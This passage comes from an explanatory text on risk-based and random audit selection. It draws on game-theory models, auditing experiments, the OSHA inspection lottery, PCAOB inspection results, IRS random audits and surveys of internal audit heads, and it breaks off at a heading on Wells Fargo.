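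The models also assume that people calculate their expected payoff. Someone with gambling debts may ignore a negative expected payoff, and others may greatly overestimate the chance of an audit. Employees who see one audit every few years can't learn the true probability from experience, so the company has to tell them how it selects units. Laboratory experiments can test how people respond.

Penalties are often less certain than the models assume. Managers may be unwilling to dismiss a top salesperson, and the company may be unable to penalize an employee who has resigned. If the company imposes its penalty of 10 only half the time, the expected penalty is 5, which is below the 6.3 needed to protect both units.

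Raising the penalty can't always make up for this, because laws and limited liability cap penalties, as Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) point out in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*. In their model, audits sometimes wrongly accuse honest people, so once there is just enough auditing to deter cheating, more of it adds only cost and false accusations. A company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more checks.

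The two-unit example assumes that auditors always detect cheating in the unit they visit. If they miss one case in four, deterring cheating requires an audit probability of 67% in H and 38% in L. These add up to 105%, so one audit can no longer deter cheating in both units, even with the penalty of 10. Cheating then has an expected gain of about 0.3 under the best mixture. Quick visits that miss cheating may therefore deter less than their frequency suggests.

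### Mixing ranked and random selection

Ranking units by risk is suitable for accidents, and random selection makes it harder for people to exploit the ranking. Most units face both accidents and deliberate exploitation, so a plan should use both methods. Suppose the ice cream company chooses eight of its ten audits by rank and draws the other two at random from the remaining 22 units. Each of those 22 units then has a 9% chance of being audited in any given year, and a 38% chance of being audited at least once in five years.

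A 9% chance of an audit is a weak deterrent, because it stops cheating only if the penalty is at least ten times the gain. The auditors could replace the two random audits with eight short ones, which would raise the chance to 36%. If a short audit detected only half of what a full one would, the effective chance would be 18%, and a penalty of 4.5 times the gain would be enough. Short audits deter better than full ones as long as the increase in frequency outweighs the loss in detection.

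Employees should know that any unit can be drawn for a random audit, but not which units have been drawn. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) likewise notes that a random schedule creates no surprise if the audited party sees it in advance. The board could approve the number of random audits and the list of eligible units, and the auditors could draw each unit shortly before the visit. Recently audited units should stay on the list, or their managers will know that they can't be drawn again.

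Giving every unit some chance of an audit is a cautious rule that the models do not always recommend. The rule makes sense because auditors seldom know enough about people's gains from misconduct, or their opportunities for it, to tell which units they can safely ignore. A random audit can also uncover an accidental failure in a unit whose risk was mistakenly rated low, even if the chance of an audit was too small to deter anyone.

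## Laboratory experiments on risk-based auditing

Game theory can predict how a calculating cheater would respond to an audit plan, but not whether auditors think about that response or whether managers notice gaps in the plan. To study these questions, researchers put people in a simplified audit, change one thing at a time, and randomly assign participants to the different versions. If the groups behave differently by more than luck would explain, the change caused the difference. Such clean comparisons are rare in real companies, because the units that auditors visit most also differ from the rest in many other ways.

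Most of these experiments come from external auditing, where auditors divide their effort among clients, or among accounts such as inventory or trade receivables, and look for misstatements. Internal auditors face a similar choice when they rank factories and payroll systems, so the patterns of behaviour may carry over, but there is little reason to expect effects of the same size.

### Auditors who trust the risk labels

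Bowlin (2011), in *Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk of Fraud*, had some participants play auditors and others play managers. The auditors divided their resources among accounts that differed in non-strategic risk, the chance of an unintentional misstatement. The managers could override an account, which meant misstating it on purpose.

The auditors concentrated on the accounts with high non-strategic risk, and the managers exploited this by overriding the low-risk accounts more often. The manager in the two-unit game similarly cheated in the unit that auditors never visited.

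Bowlin then prompted some auditors to predict what the managers expected of them and how the managers would respond. These auditors put more resources into the low-risk accounts. In *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?*, the dissertation behind the article, Bowlin adds that they used more resources in total and put almost all of the increase into low-risk accounts. The auditors without the prompt must therefore have had resources to spare, so scarcity alone can't explain why they neglected those accounts. A larger budget led auditors to use more resources overall but didn't much change the prompt's relative effect.

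A chief audit executive could easily use the same prompt. Before settling the plan, the team could write down which units the managers expect it to skip and what a dishonest person in those units could do. At the ice cream company, this might draw attention to a depot that auditors have rated low-risk for ten years.

Risk ratings may themselves distract auditors from managers' incentives. In *Contrast Effects and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk of Fraud*, a 2015 conference paper, auditors who saw accounts with different risks of error used that difference as a shortcut and paid little attention to incentives. When the accounts had the same risk of error, the auditors paid more attention to incentives, such as the penalty for misreporting. But they worked harder when the penalty was large, although according to game theory they should have checked less.

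In *Does Intent Modify Risk-Based Auditing?*, Kachelmeier, Majors and Williamson (2014) found that participants in an audit-like role adjusted their effort to the level of risk less closely when another person's deliberate actions created the risk than when it arose unintentionally. The probabilities and consequences were the same in both cases. Kachelmeier and colleagues think the participants reacted emotionally to the presence of intent instead of calculating. This looks irrational in the experiment, but in practice a manager would find such an auditor harder to exploit, because a low risk rating would no longer guarantee a light check.

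This seems to conflict with Bowlin's result, in which auditors followed the ratings and left themselves open to exploitation. One possible explanation is that people respond to intent when it is obvious but don't look for it. Bowlin's auditors had to work out that a low rating would attract fraud, and the prompt may have helped mostly by making them consider whether it would.

### Telling managers that auditors think ahead

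Auditors who move effort to low-risk accounts can find more fraud there, but they deter it only if managers expect them to look there. Chez Sealy of the University of Alabama and Chad Simon of Utah State University tested how managers' beliefs about their auditors affect their decisions. In the study, as the University of Alabama's *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand* describes it, some auditors follow standard procedures and aim for an efficient audit. Others consider how managers might manipulate the accounts, and the most strategic also anticipate how managers will react to the audit itself.

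Managers were less likely to commit fraud when they learned that their auditors reasoned in either of the two strategic ways, because they thought they were more likely to get caught. According to the University of Alabama, managers who committed fraud anyway put more effort into hiding it. Utah State University's *New Study Finds Audit “Signals” Can Deter Fraud Before It Happens* (2025) says only that managers expected to put more effort into hiding it.

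Extra concealment could cancel part of the benefit. In an invented example, 20 of 100 managers would normally commit fraud and auditors would catch half of them, leaving 10 frauds undetected. If the message cuts the number of frauds to 12 but better concealment lets auditors catch only a quarter, 9 remain undetected. Total fraud falls by 40%, but undetected fraud falls by only 10%. An audit team that advertises its strategic thinking therefore shouldn't take a fall in detected fraud as proof of success, since part of the fall may come from better concealment.

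Sending the message also takes little effort, so auditors can easily bluff. Sealy and Simon expect the message to be most useful when a new audit partner arrives or managers have little experience of the audit team. Internal auditors often work with the same managers for years, so the managers will find out if the auditors promise unpredictable audits and then repeat last year's tests.

### Managing the risk of an inspection

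Honest people also respond to a risk-based plan, because they have to decide where to put their own effort. Bhaskar (2019) studied this in *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?*, using a game modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American regulator that inspects external audits. Here the external auditors are inspected, so they are in a similar position to a factory manager who expects a visit from internal audit.

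The experiment involved 105 undergraduates. Bhaskar analysed data from the 96 who later showed they understood the penalty for wrongly approving accounts. In each of 20 periods, a participant checked two clients, one with a 20% chance of a misstatement and one with a 40% chance. The participant could use up to six units of effort in total, at least one on each client, and saved money by using fewer. More effort made the participant less likely to miss a misstatement.

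The participant then received an imperfect signal about each client and approved or rejected its accounts. The participant lost 500 points for each rejection, and 6,000 points for approving misstated accounts if the misstatement was discovered, which happened half the time.

Forty-seven of the 96 participants also faced inspections. Inspections took place in half of the periods on average, and each had a 95% chance of falling on the higher-risk client. In any period, the higher-risk client therefore had a 47.5% chance of being inspected and the lower-risk client a 2.5% chance. Participants lost 150 points for each inspection, plus up to 150 more if they had made too little effort. At the end, the experimenter read out everyone's penalties to the group.

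The experiment has a 2 × 2 design, with inspections present or absent and client risk higher or lower. Bhaskar set the payoffs so that spending three units on each client and always following the signal was the most profitable strategy with or without inspections. A correct calculation of earnings therefore could not explain any change in behaviour that inspections caused.

| Group | Effort on lower-risk client | Effort on higher-risk client | Warnings ignored, lower-risk client | Warnings ignored, higher-risk client |
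|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspections | 2.41 | 2.57 | 8.8% | 10.3% |
| Inspections | 2.27 | 3.38 | 14.2% | 6.0% |

Warnings that the accounts contained a misstatement were right 90% of the time. Ignoring a warning had an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.5 × 6,000 = 2,700 points, compared with 500 for rejecting the accounts.

Inspections clearly raised effort on the higher-risk client and had no significant effect on effort for the lower-risk client. They probably also worsened decisions about the lower-risk client, but the evidence for this is weaker and the size of the harm is uncertain. After Bhaskar adjusted for the period and the session, the share of warnings that participants ignored for that client rose with inspections from 7.3% to 15.1%, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064). The difference between the two clients within the inspected group was clearer, with 15.1% of warnings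 ignored for the lower-risk client and 9.1% for the higher-risk client (p = 0.013). A preliminary experiment with 44 participants, in which warnings were always right, found a larger rise for the lower-risk client, from 2.4% to 19.3%.

Averaged across the two clients, the unadjusted share of ignored warnings barely changed, from 9.6% to 10.1%. Inspections seem to have shifted bad decisions towards the client that inspectors rarely visited, rather than making decisions worse overall. An inspector might accept that trade if the lower-risk client really is low-risk, but it is a bad trade if the rating is wrong or if a failure there would be much more severe.

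Bhaskar's explanation is that inspections cause anxiety, which makes people focus narrowly on the threat and use poor shortcuts elsewhere. After the last period, participants rated how much pressure they had felt over each client and how nervous they had been. Those who faced inspections reported more pressure over the higher-risk client, those who reported more pressure were also more nervous, and more nervous participants ignored more warnings.

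But the inspected group as a whole was not significantly more nervous than the other group. Participants also rated their nervousness after making their decisions, so bad decisions may have made some of them nervous, although the pattern remained when Bhaskar controlled for their earnings. *Effects of risk-based inspections on auditor behavior* (Shefchik, 2014), Bhaskar's dissertation under an earlier surname, reports a supplemental experiment in which people did feel more anxious under inspections. This makes it more plausible that inspections cause anxiety, but the evidence that anxiety leads to bad decisions is still correlational.

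The harm may also depend on tight resources. In another study, with 42 participants, Bhaskar raised the limit on effort from six units to seven. Inspections no longer worsened decisions about the lower-risk client, but they also stopped raising effort more for the higher-risk client than for the lower-risk one. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even under the limit of six, inspected participants used only about 5.6 units on average, so many of them could have worked harder on the lower-risk client.

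Experienced auditors respond to inspections much as Bhaskar's undergraduates did. The American Accounting Association's *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions* summarises an experiment in which Detzen, Gold and Wright asked 182 experienced auditors to plan an audit. When trade receivables had a high rather than a low risk of inspection, the auditors planned about seven more hours for that account, although its risk of misstatement was the same. Unlike the students, they also took hours away from accounts that inspectors were less likely to examine, even where the risk of misstatement was high.

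A factory manager could do the same by keeping perfect temperature logs for the auditors while neglecting the machine swabs. The American Accounting Association suggests that regulators consider more random inspections. Bhaskar agrees that this might help but warns that it could also increase anxiety, because people who fear an inspection would no longer know how to prepare. No participants in these experiments faced random selection, so the results don't show whether it would help.

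These experiments also provide little evidence about rare disasters. Bhaskar's participants met misstatements regularly and received feedback after every period. Few of them would have seen a one-in-500 failure in 20 periods. The stakes were also small. Participants earned $19.55 on average, and the roughly one in seven who ended with a negative balance received nothing from the game but owed nothing. Short games with such small stakes can't show whether people would neglect a control even more without feedback to correct them, or take much greater care when lives depend on it.

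### More testing in the wrong place

Auditors can correctly identify an area as high-risk and still choose tests that miss the problem. In *How Do Audit Seniors Respond to Heightened Fraud Risk?*, Hammersley, Johnstone and Kadous (2011) asked 54 audit seniors to design tests of a fictional client's revenue. Audit seniors plan and supervise much of the work on an external audit, and those in the study had more than three years' experience on average.

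The researchers hid a fraud in the case and modelled it on a real enforcement action. The company had inflated its sales through a few distributors by pushing more goods on them than they needed and recording sales of goods it had not yet delivered. The case contained enough clues for an auditor to suspect this scheme. The researchers told one group that the company had a serious weakness in its controls over recording revenue, and told the other that the results of the control tests were not yet available.

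The auditors who knew about the weakness rated the risk of fraud higher and changed the standard tests more, but their plans were worse. According to Goizueta Business School, where Kadous teaches, they mostly increased sample sizes indiscriminately, which made the audit less efficient and no more likely to uncover the fraud.

Larger random samples help little when few distributors are involved in the fraud. If a client has 1,000 distributors and five are involved, a random sample of 30 has about a 14% chance of including at least one of the five. Doubling the sample raises the chance to only 27%, and the auditor might still accept a false sale because the invoice looks genuine. An auditor who suspected the scheme could instead contact distributors whose orders jumped just before the end of the year and ask whether they had received and resold the goods.

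The control weakness was unrelated to the hidden fraud, so it may have distracted the auditors as well as alarming them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Hammersley and colleagues don't claim to know why the plans got worse. The seniors also worked alone, whereas in a real audit a manager or partner might have corrected their plans. Still, a risk rating only indicated that revenue needed more attention. To choose a useful test, the seniors needed an idea of how someone might be faking revenue, and the researchers recommend training auditors to recognise the warning signs of particular schemes.

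## What inspection records and randomised inspections show

An audit team can't tell from its own records whether it audits the right units, because those records don't cover the units it skipped. Suppose the ice cream company's auditors visit ten high-rated units and find serious control failures in four of them. If eight of the 20 units they skipped have similar failures, the rate is 40% in both groups, and choosing ten units at random would have found as many failures on average.

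Comparing units before and after an audit is also misleading. Auditors tend to visit a unit after a bad year, and a bad year is partly bad luck, so the next one will probably be better with or without an audit.

Random selection solves both problems. If auditors choose at random which of many similar units to visit, the unvisited units show what would have happened without a visit. And if auditors draw some visits at random from all units, the failure rate in those visits estimates the rate across all units. The randomised evidence below comes from government regulators, not internal auditors. Regulators inspect thousands of similar workplaces or tax returns and can impose fines, which internal auditors can't. Their results are therefore a better guide to how ranking works than to how much good an internal audit does.

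### A lottery for workplace inspections

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners oversee about 8 million workplaces and can inspect less than 1% of them, according to the blog post *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (Conversable Economist, 2024). From 1999 to 2014, OSHA chose some of its inspections through its Site-Specific Targeting programme. Each year it listed about 3,500 workplaces in hazardous industries that had reported the highest injury rates two years earlier, and put the next 7,000 or so on a second list. When a local office couldn't inspect its whole list, software picked workplaces from it at random.

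Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used this lottery as an experiment in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. Their sample has 16,141 entries from the 2001 to 2010 lists, each for one workplace in one year. The software selected 6,977 for inspection and did not select the other 9,164. More than half of the sample was in manufacturing, and most of the rest was in warehousing, transport, wholesale trade and nursing homes.

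On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep someone off work for at least a day) over the next five years, a fall of 9%. The researchers value the benefit at roughly $125,000 per inspection, about 35 times what the visit cost OSHA. That ratio leaves out whatever employers spent on making their workplaces safer.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the 9% suggests. Johnson and colleagues estimate that being chosen in the lottery cut serious injuries by 3.5%, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly range from almost nothing to about 7%. The effect of an actual inspection is larger because the lottery didn't fully determine who was inspected. Within four years, inspectors had visited 78% of the chosen workplaces and 28% of the others.

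*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, is more cautious. It reports the analysis the researchers specified in advance, which covered four years instead of five and did not correct for inspections of workplaces that lost the lottery. In that analysis, each inspection prevented 0.8 injuries, or 4%, but the result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The foundation calls this "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence".

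An earlier study by the same researchers makes a real effect more likely. It found that injury rates fell by 9.4% at Californian workplaces after random inspections, according to the three researchers' essay in The Regulatory Review, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). Employers in the national study reported their own injuries, and an inspection might have led some to hide injuries or to record them more fully. When the researchers excluded every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for poor record-keeping, the effect of being chosen rose slightly, to 4.0%.

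### Ranking by harm and ranking by avoidable harm

The lottery included only workplaces with many injuries. Those on the first list averaged 12.8 injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, compared with 2.3 in the private sector as a whole. The experiment therefore shows that inspecting dangerous workplaces helps, but not that it helps more than inspecting ordinary ones. The researchers could still compare different ways of ranking the workplaces on the lists.

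The researchers split the lottery sample in half at random and used one half to train two machine-learning models. One model predicted how many serious injuries a workplace would have if nobody inspected it, and the other predicted how many injuries an inspection would prevent. They then ranked the workplaces in the other half with each model and used the lottery results to estimate how many injuries inspections had prevented at the workplaces ranked near the top. They repeated this with 250 different splits and scaled the results up to the full lists.

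| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Lottery among those with high injury rates two years earlier (actual programme) | 1.0 |
| Most injuries over the past four years | 1.9 |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 |
| Most injuries that an inspection is predicted to prevent | 2.2 |

Each rule uses the same number of inspections. The best rule would have prevented up to 16,000 more injuries over the decade, which the researchers value at up to $850 million. These are estimates, since OSHA never used the alternative rules.

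The last rule ranks workplaces by avoidable harm, in line with the value-of-information argument. Ranking by expected harm does almost as well, probably because workplaces with more injuries also have more preventable ones. If an inspection prevents 9% of injuries everywhere, it prevents 3.6 at a workplace that would have had 40 and 0.9 at one that would have had 10, so both rules rank the first workplace higher. The rules differ in cases like the ice cream company's old cold store, where the loss is large but another audit would hardly reduce it.

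Avoidable harm is also harder to predict than total harm, because researchers can count the injuries at an uninspected workplace but cannot observe how many an inspection would have prevented. The small lead of the last rule may therefore be noise. In one check on the lists for 2007 to 2010, the order was reversed. Being chosen for inspection prevented 0.8 to 1.0 injuries a year at the workplaces with the most predicted injuries, and 0.6 to 0.7 at those with the largest predicted benefit. The standard errors were about 0.3, so the check does not show which rule prevents more injuries.

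The OSHA results are the best evidence here for ranking by risk, but they apply only to measured risk. The model predicted injuries with each employer's existing safety measures in place, so it estimated residual risk, and it based those estimates on past injuries. The results don't support trusting a ranking by recorded residual risk when those records rely on untested controls.

Counting injuries over four years, without machine learning, achieved three-quarters of the best model's improvement. Conversable Economist explains that injury rates vary widely from year to year, so a workplace can get onto OSHA's list because of one accident that it has already dealt with. Some of the gain may also come from workplace size, because OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 workers, while the models predicted the number of injuries, which favours large sites where one visit can protect more people.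 An internal audit team that ranks units by last year's incidents could use a spreadsheet to count incidents over several years and rank units by number rather than rate.

The estimates assume that employers would not behave differently under a new rule. To test this, Johnson and colleagues looked at workplaces with injury rates close to the cutoff for an OSHA inspection list. Being just above the cutoff raised the chance of an inspection by about 31 percentage points, but uninspected workplaces just above it had no fewer injuries afterwards than those just below. Employers also didn't seem to under-report injuries to stay off the lists. However, they had little to react to, because OSHA didn't tell workplaces that they were on a list until an inspector arrived unannounced, and the cutoffs usually changed every year. Managers who know their auditors' scoring formula do have something to react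 to, so this result doesn't contradict the models in which people exploit a predictable plan.

### Random and risk-based picks in one programme

The PCAOB, which inspects American accounting firms' audits of public companies, chooses some audits by risk and others at random. From 2022 to 2024, random picks made up 16% to 21% of its selections each year at the firms it inspects annually, and risk-based picks made up 74% to 78%. A team that looks at emerging problems chose the rest. The same inspectors examine both kinds of pick in the same year, so comparing the results tests the risk ranking directly.

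The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports the results, including provisional 2024 figures for serious deficiencies. A deficiency is serious, and listed in Part I.A of the PCAOB's reports, when the accounting firm approved a company's accounts or financial controls without enough evidence.

| | Random picks | Risk-based picks |
|---|---|---|
| Serious deficiency, 2023 | 39% | 40% |
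| Serious deficiency, 2024 | 19% | 37% |
| Any deficiency, 2023 | 67% | 67% |
| Any deficiency, 2024 | 76% | 74% |

The PCAOB also reports an overall rate of 39% for serious deficiencies in 2024. This rate is not comparable with the 19% because it covers all inspected firms, including small ones that the PCAOB visits about every three years. Those small firms that are outside the global accounting networks had a rate of 61%.

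In 2024, audits that the PCAOB selected by risk were about twice as likely to have a serious deficiency as audits it selected at random. In 2023, selecting by risk did no better than selecting at random. The PCAOB probably drew fewer than about 100 audits at random each year, so the random rate could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction by chance. The 2024 gap is too large to dismiss as chance, but the ranking may have had a modest advantage in 2023 that the sample was too small to show. When deficiencies of every severity are counted, the ranking did not help to find them in either year.

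A tie could also mean that the threat of inspection works. If accounting firms take extra care over the clients that inspectors are likely to examine, as Bhaskar's participants did, those audits will have fewer deficiencies and the ranking will look worse than it is. The gap in 2024 also has other possible explanations. Risky audits are often complicated, which leaves more room for deficiencies, and inspectors may search harder when they know that an audit was chosen for its risk.

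Even a large gap shows only that inspectors found more problems, not that they prevented more harm. A deficiency is a weakness in a safeguard, and the accounts may be correct despite it. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, reports in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led the client to correct its published accounts.

The PCAOB also varies which areas of an audit it examines. Besides obvious areas such as revenue, inspectors review some that they have rarely examined before or that seem more routine. They found deficiencies in 14% of these areas in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024.

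The 2025 results show how much a deficiency rate can depend on the inspector. Ho and Flook (2026) report in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that the combined rate for the four largest firms was 26% in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, which the firm credits to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, also improved but still had rates of 34% and 33%.

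A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), puts the odds that chance explains the fall at the four largest firms at 1 in 14,000. Earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. The post suggests that the regulator has become more lenient now that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees it, has replaced most of its board and cut its budget, but describes this as speculation about a confidential process.

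Headline deficiency rates are inconclusive. The PCAOB warns in *Inspection Data for U.S. Global Network Firms* that the audits it reviews are not a representative sample and that results may not be comparable between years. Comparing random and risk-based picks within the same year is more reliable, because a lenient inspector would probably be lenient with both. That comparison may become harder to make, because the PCAOB's new board plans to look at firms' overall quality control instead of deficiencies in individual audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

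### Tax audits that recover money and tax audits that measure

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) targets most of its audits at people who probably owe money, but it has long run separate random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. Its National Research Program selects returns for these audits at random from groups based on features such as income. The IRS also uses the results to build the formula that scores returns for targeted audits.

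Random audits can show which risk factors matter. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024), people misreport about 1% of income when an employer or bank also reports most of it to the IRS, and about 55% when there is little or no such reporting. If the IRS had audited only returns that already looked suspicious, it couldn't have estimated either figure for taxpayers in general.

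Auditors can still miss problems when cases are selected at random. Some IRS examiners find more than others, so the IRS estimates what the best examiner would have found in every case. This raises its estimate of the tax that individuals underreport from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. IRS officials don't know whether the adjustment is too large or too small, and it doesn't account for any kind of evasion that every examiner misses.

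The random sample has shrunk from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 4,000, which the IRS attributes to declining resources. For 2021, the IRS drew only 1,500 of the 4,000 from the whole population, using a model to find unfamiliar kinds of error. It chose the other 2,500 because they were likely to yield a large tax change.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They worked with the IRS and used its random audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results were already known. In their simulation, an algorithm chose 600 returns a year out of more than 10,000, received the results after a delay, and updated its predictions. It also estimated the average underpayment across all the returns. They repeated the simulation 20 times on different subsets of the data.

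| Method | Unpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate between runs | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Highest predicted, with 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Risk-weighted lottery | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |

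Choosing audits purely by ranking found more than three times as much unpaid tax as choosing them at random, but its estimate of the average underpayment was off by 16.4%. Making one audit in ten random cut that error to 6.1%. The three methods that use predictions found amounts of tax too close to separate statistically, so including random audits reduced the tax found by little or no measurable amount.

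The researchers' own method, the risk-weighted lottery, sorts returns into groups by predicted underpayment. It draws a group at random, with riskier groups more likely to be drawn, and then picks a return at random from that group. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the researchers can estimate the total by dividing each result by that chance. A return with a one-in-five chance, for example, counts as five returns.

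The ice cream company could do the same. Suppose its auditors give ten high-rated units a 60% chance of an audit and 20 low-rated units a 20% chance, which makes ten audits on average. If they find three failures among the high-rated units and one among the low-rated units, they estimate the number of failing units as:

3 ÷ 0.6 + 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 + 5 = 10

But the estimate would have been 5 if they had happened to miss the single low-rated failure, and 15 if they had found two.

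The lottery in the tax study has the same weakness. Its 0.4% error is an average over 20 runs, in which large overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, but a tax authority gets only one run. Combining the average error with the spread gives a typical miss of about 31% for the lottery, 19% for pure ranking and 10% for ranking with a random tenth. Henderson and colleagues still prefer the lottery for public policy because its estimates are right on average by design, while nobody can guarantee in advance how biased a predictive model will be. They also show that other settings reduce the spread but raise less revenue. For an internal audit team that mainly wants to know whether its ranking has gone wrong, the simpler method of ranking with a random tenth looks like the better choice.

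### What a small random share can find

The PCAOB and tax results make a good empirical case for choosing some audits at random. Auditors will miss some findings this way, since random tax audits were more likely than targeted ones to find almost nothing. But random selection lets auditors check their ranking against units they didn't choose, and correct the scores if the low-rated units turn out to be just as bad as the high-rated ones.

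An internal audit team would learn this slowly. If the ice cream company audits two of its lower-ranked units at random each year, it will have ten results after five years. If all ten units have sound controls, the auditors can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of the lower-ranked units have a serious failure. A bank with 500 branches could learn much more. It could also copy OSHA by holding a lottery among its high-rated branches, then comparing later losses at the branches picked with losses at those not picked.

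These findings all depend on events that happen often. Workplaces that OSHA's lottery did not select for inspection averaged 4.6 serious injuries a year. Using past records and other data, the researchers' model explained about 70% of the variation in later injuries between workplaces. PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in a large share of the audits they inspected, and almost half of the random tax audits found at least $200.

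Rare disasters provide no such data. Suppose each workplace in the OSHA sample had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a deadly explosion every year, and an inspection halved it. Even if OSHA had inspected every chosen workplace and no others, the 6,977 chosen workplaces would have had about 1.7 explosions over five years, compared with about 3.5 without inspections. A difference of two explosions could easily be luck, so even an experiment with more than 16,000 entries would probably not show that inspections prevent half of all explosions. Ranking by injury counts could also send inspectors to the wrong places, since a warehouse with dozens of back injuries would rank above a chemical plant that has had no accidents yet.

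## Surveys of audit departments and two documented failures

Companies usually keep internal audit reports confidential, so most evidence about how auditors plan comes from surveys of audit heads and official inquiries into disasters. The surveys cover hundreds of teams but rely on auditors' own accounts. The inquiries are far more detailed but happen only after something has gone badly wrong.

### Where audit heads see risk and where they spend time

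The Chartered IIA's *Risk in Focus 2026/27 Interim Report* surveyed 797 European chief audit executives and senior auditors in March and April 2026 about 16 kinds of risk. Respondents picked the five biggest risks to their organisation and the five areas that take most of the audit team's time. They also rated how mature their organisation's management of each risk is, from 1 (ad hoc) to 5 (fully embedded), and how adequate the audit coverage is, from 1 to 7.

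| Risk | Among the top five risks | Among the top five uses of audit time | Maturity (1–5) | Adequacy of audit coverage (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and data security | 86% | 80% | 3.67 | 4.90 |
| Digital disruption, new technologies and AI | 52% | 34% | 2.87 | 3.83 |
| Economic, social and geopolitical uncertainty | 51% | 8% | 3.11 | 3.28 |
| Finance, liquidity and insolvency | 28% | 44% | 4.16 | 5.04 |
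| Fraud and bribery | 16% | 42% | 3.34 | 4.89 |
| Governance and corporate reporting | 13% | 45% | 3.56 | 5.01 |

The percentages in the first two columns are shares of audit heads, not of hours. If cybersecurity is among a team's five largest areas, its audit head counts towards the 80%, whether the team spends half its time on cybersecurity or a tenth.

Cybersecurity comes first on both lists, but they otherwise have little in common. Across all 16 risks, the rank correlation between the size of a risk and its audit time is about 0.34, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The correlation between audit time and maturity is almost the same, at 0.35. With only 16 categories, either figure could be due to chance. Still, audit time doesn't seem to follow the size of a risk any more closely than it follows how well the organisation already manages that risk.

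The Chartered IIA suspects that many plans are built around familiar, compliance-driven topics. That is plausible, but a mismatch between risk and audit time is not always a mistake. Auditors can't prevent a war or a recession, and if they check whether the company has a second supplier or enough cash, they would probably record that time under supply chains or finance. Fraud may rank low because controls limit it, in which case someone has to keep testing those controls. The survey asked which risks organisations are "currently facing", without specifying inherent or residual risk, so the answers can't show which explanation is right.

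The gap for digital disruption, the category that includes AI, is harder to justify. Audit heads rank it second for risk, give it the lowest maturity score of all 16 risks, and rate their coverage of it below the midpoint of the scale. In the 2026/27 plan, 57% have increased that coverage, a larger share than for any other risk. But the category also includes failed computer systems and competitors with better technology, so more work on it does not necessarily mean more audits of AI. Advice may also be more useful than an audit where a company has hardly begun to build controls over AI.

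Audit heads may also overrate their own plans. In the survey, they rated their confidence that coverage was proportionate to each risk on a scale from 1 to 7. The lowest average, for economic and geopolitical uncertainty, was 4.04, just above the midpoint, although only 8% listed that risk among their main uses of time.

The pattern is similar worldwide. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 Risk in Focus Global Summary* draws on a survey of more than 4,000 people in 131 countries. Digital disruption was a top-five risk for 48% of them, according to the IIA's *New report reveals geopolitical uncertainty and digital disruption risks on the rise*. The Internal Audit Foundation's *Risk in Focus Global Summary 2026 Board Briefing* lists it among the top five uses of audit time for 32%, compared with 69% for cybersecurity and 11% for geopolitical uncertainty. The next edition, the IIA's *Risk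 in Focus* for 2026/2027, has more than 3,000 responses and again finds that some of the fastest-changing risks have the lowest audit coverage.

The IIA's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), which surveyed audit heads between October and December 2025, gives a better idea of how auditors divide their effort. Cybersecurity and information technology together take roughly 20% of audit effort in most sectors, and 15% or 16% in manufacturing, the public sector and listed companies, according to the IIA's *Internal audit is being asked to do more with less*. Legal duties help to explain why the share isn't higher. 80% of audit teams in listed companies and 70% in manufacturing have a primary responsibility for work under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on financial reporting.

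Teams that want to cover new risks may also have fewer people to do it. The Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card* reports that 18% of the 373 audit heads in the Pulse survey said their staff shrank in 2025. That was up from 11% the year before and close to the 19% of 2009, during the financial crisis. In a separate IIA survey of more than 370 North American audit leaders, only four in ten thought their teams were ready to detect or respond to fraud that uses AI.

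None of these surveys connects audit plans to later losses, so they can't show whether planning by risk improves results. They also mostly cover the annual plan, and a team can choose the right areas for the year but the wrong tests. *Factors associated with the adoption of risk-based internal auditing* (2010), a survey of Portuguese audit heads by Castanheira, Rodrigues and Craig, found that most planned the year by risk, but only about a third planned individual audits that way. Auditors at one of the largest American banks left this kind of gap between the risk ranking and the tests.

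### Wells Fargo: a top risk that auditors did not test

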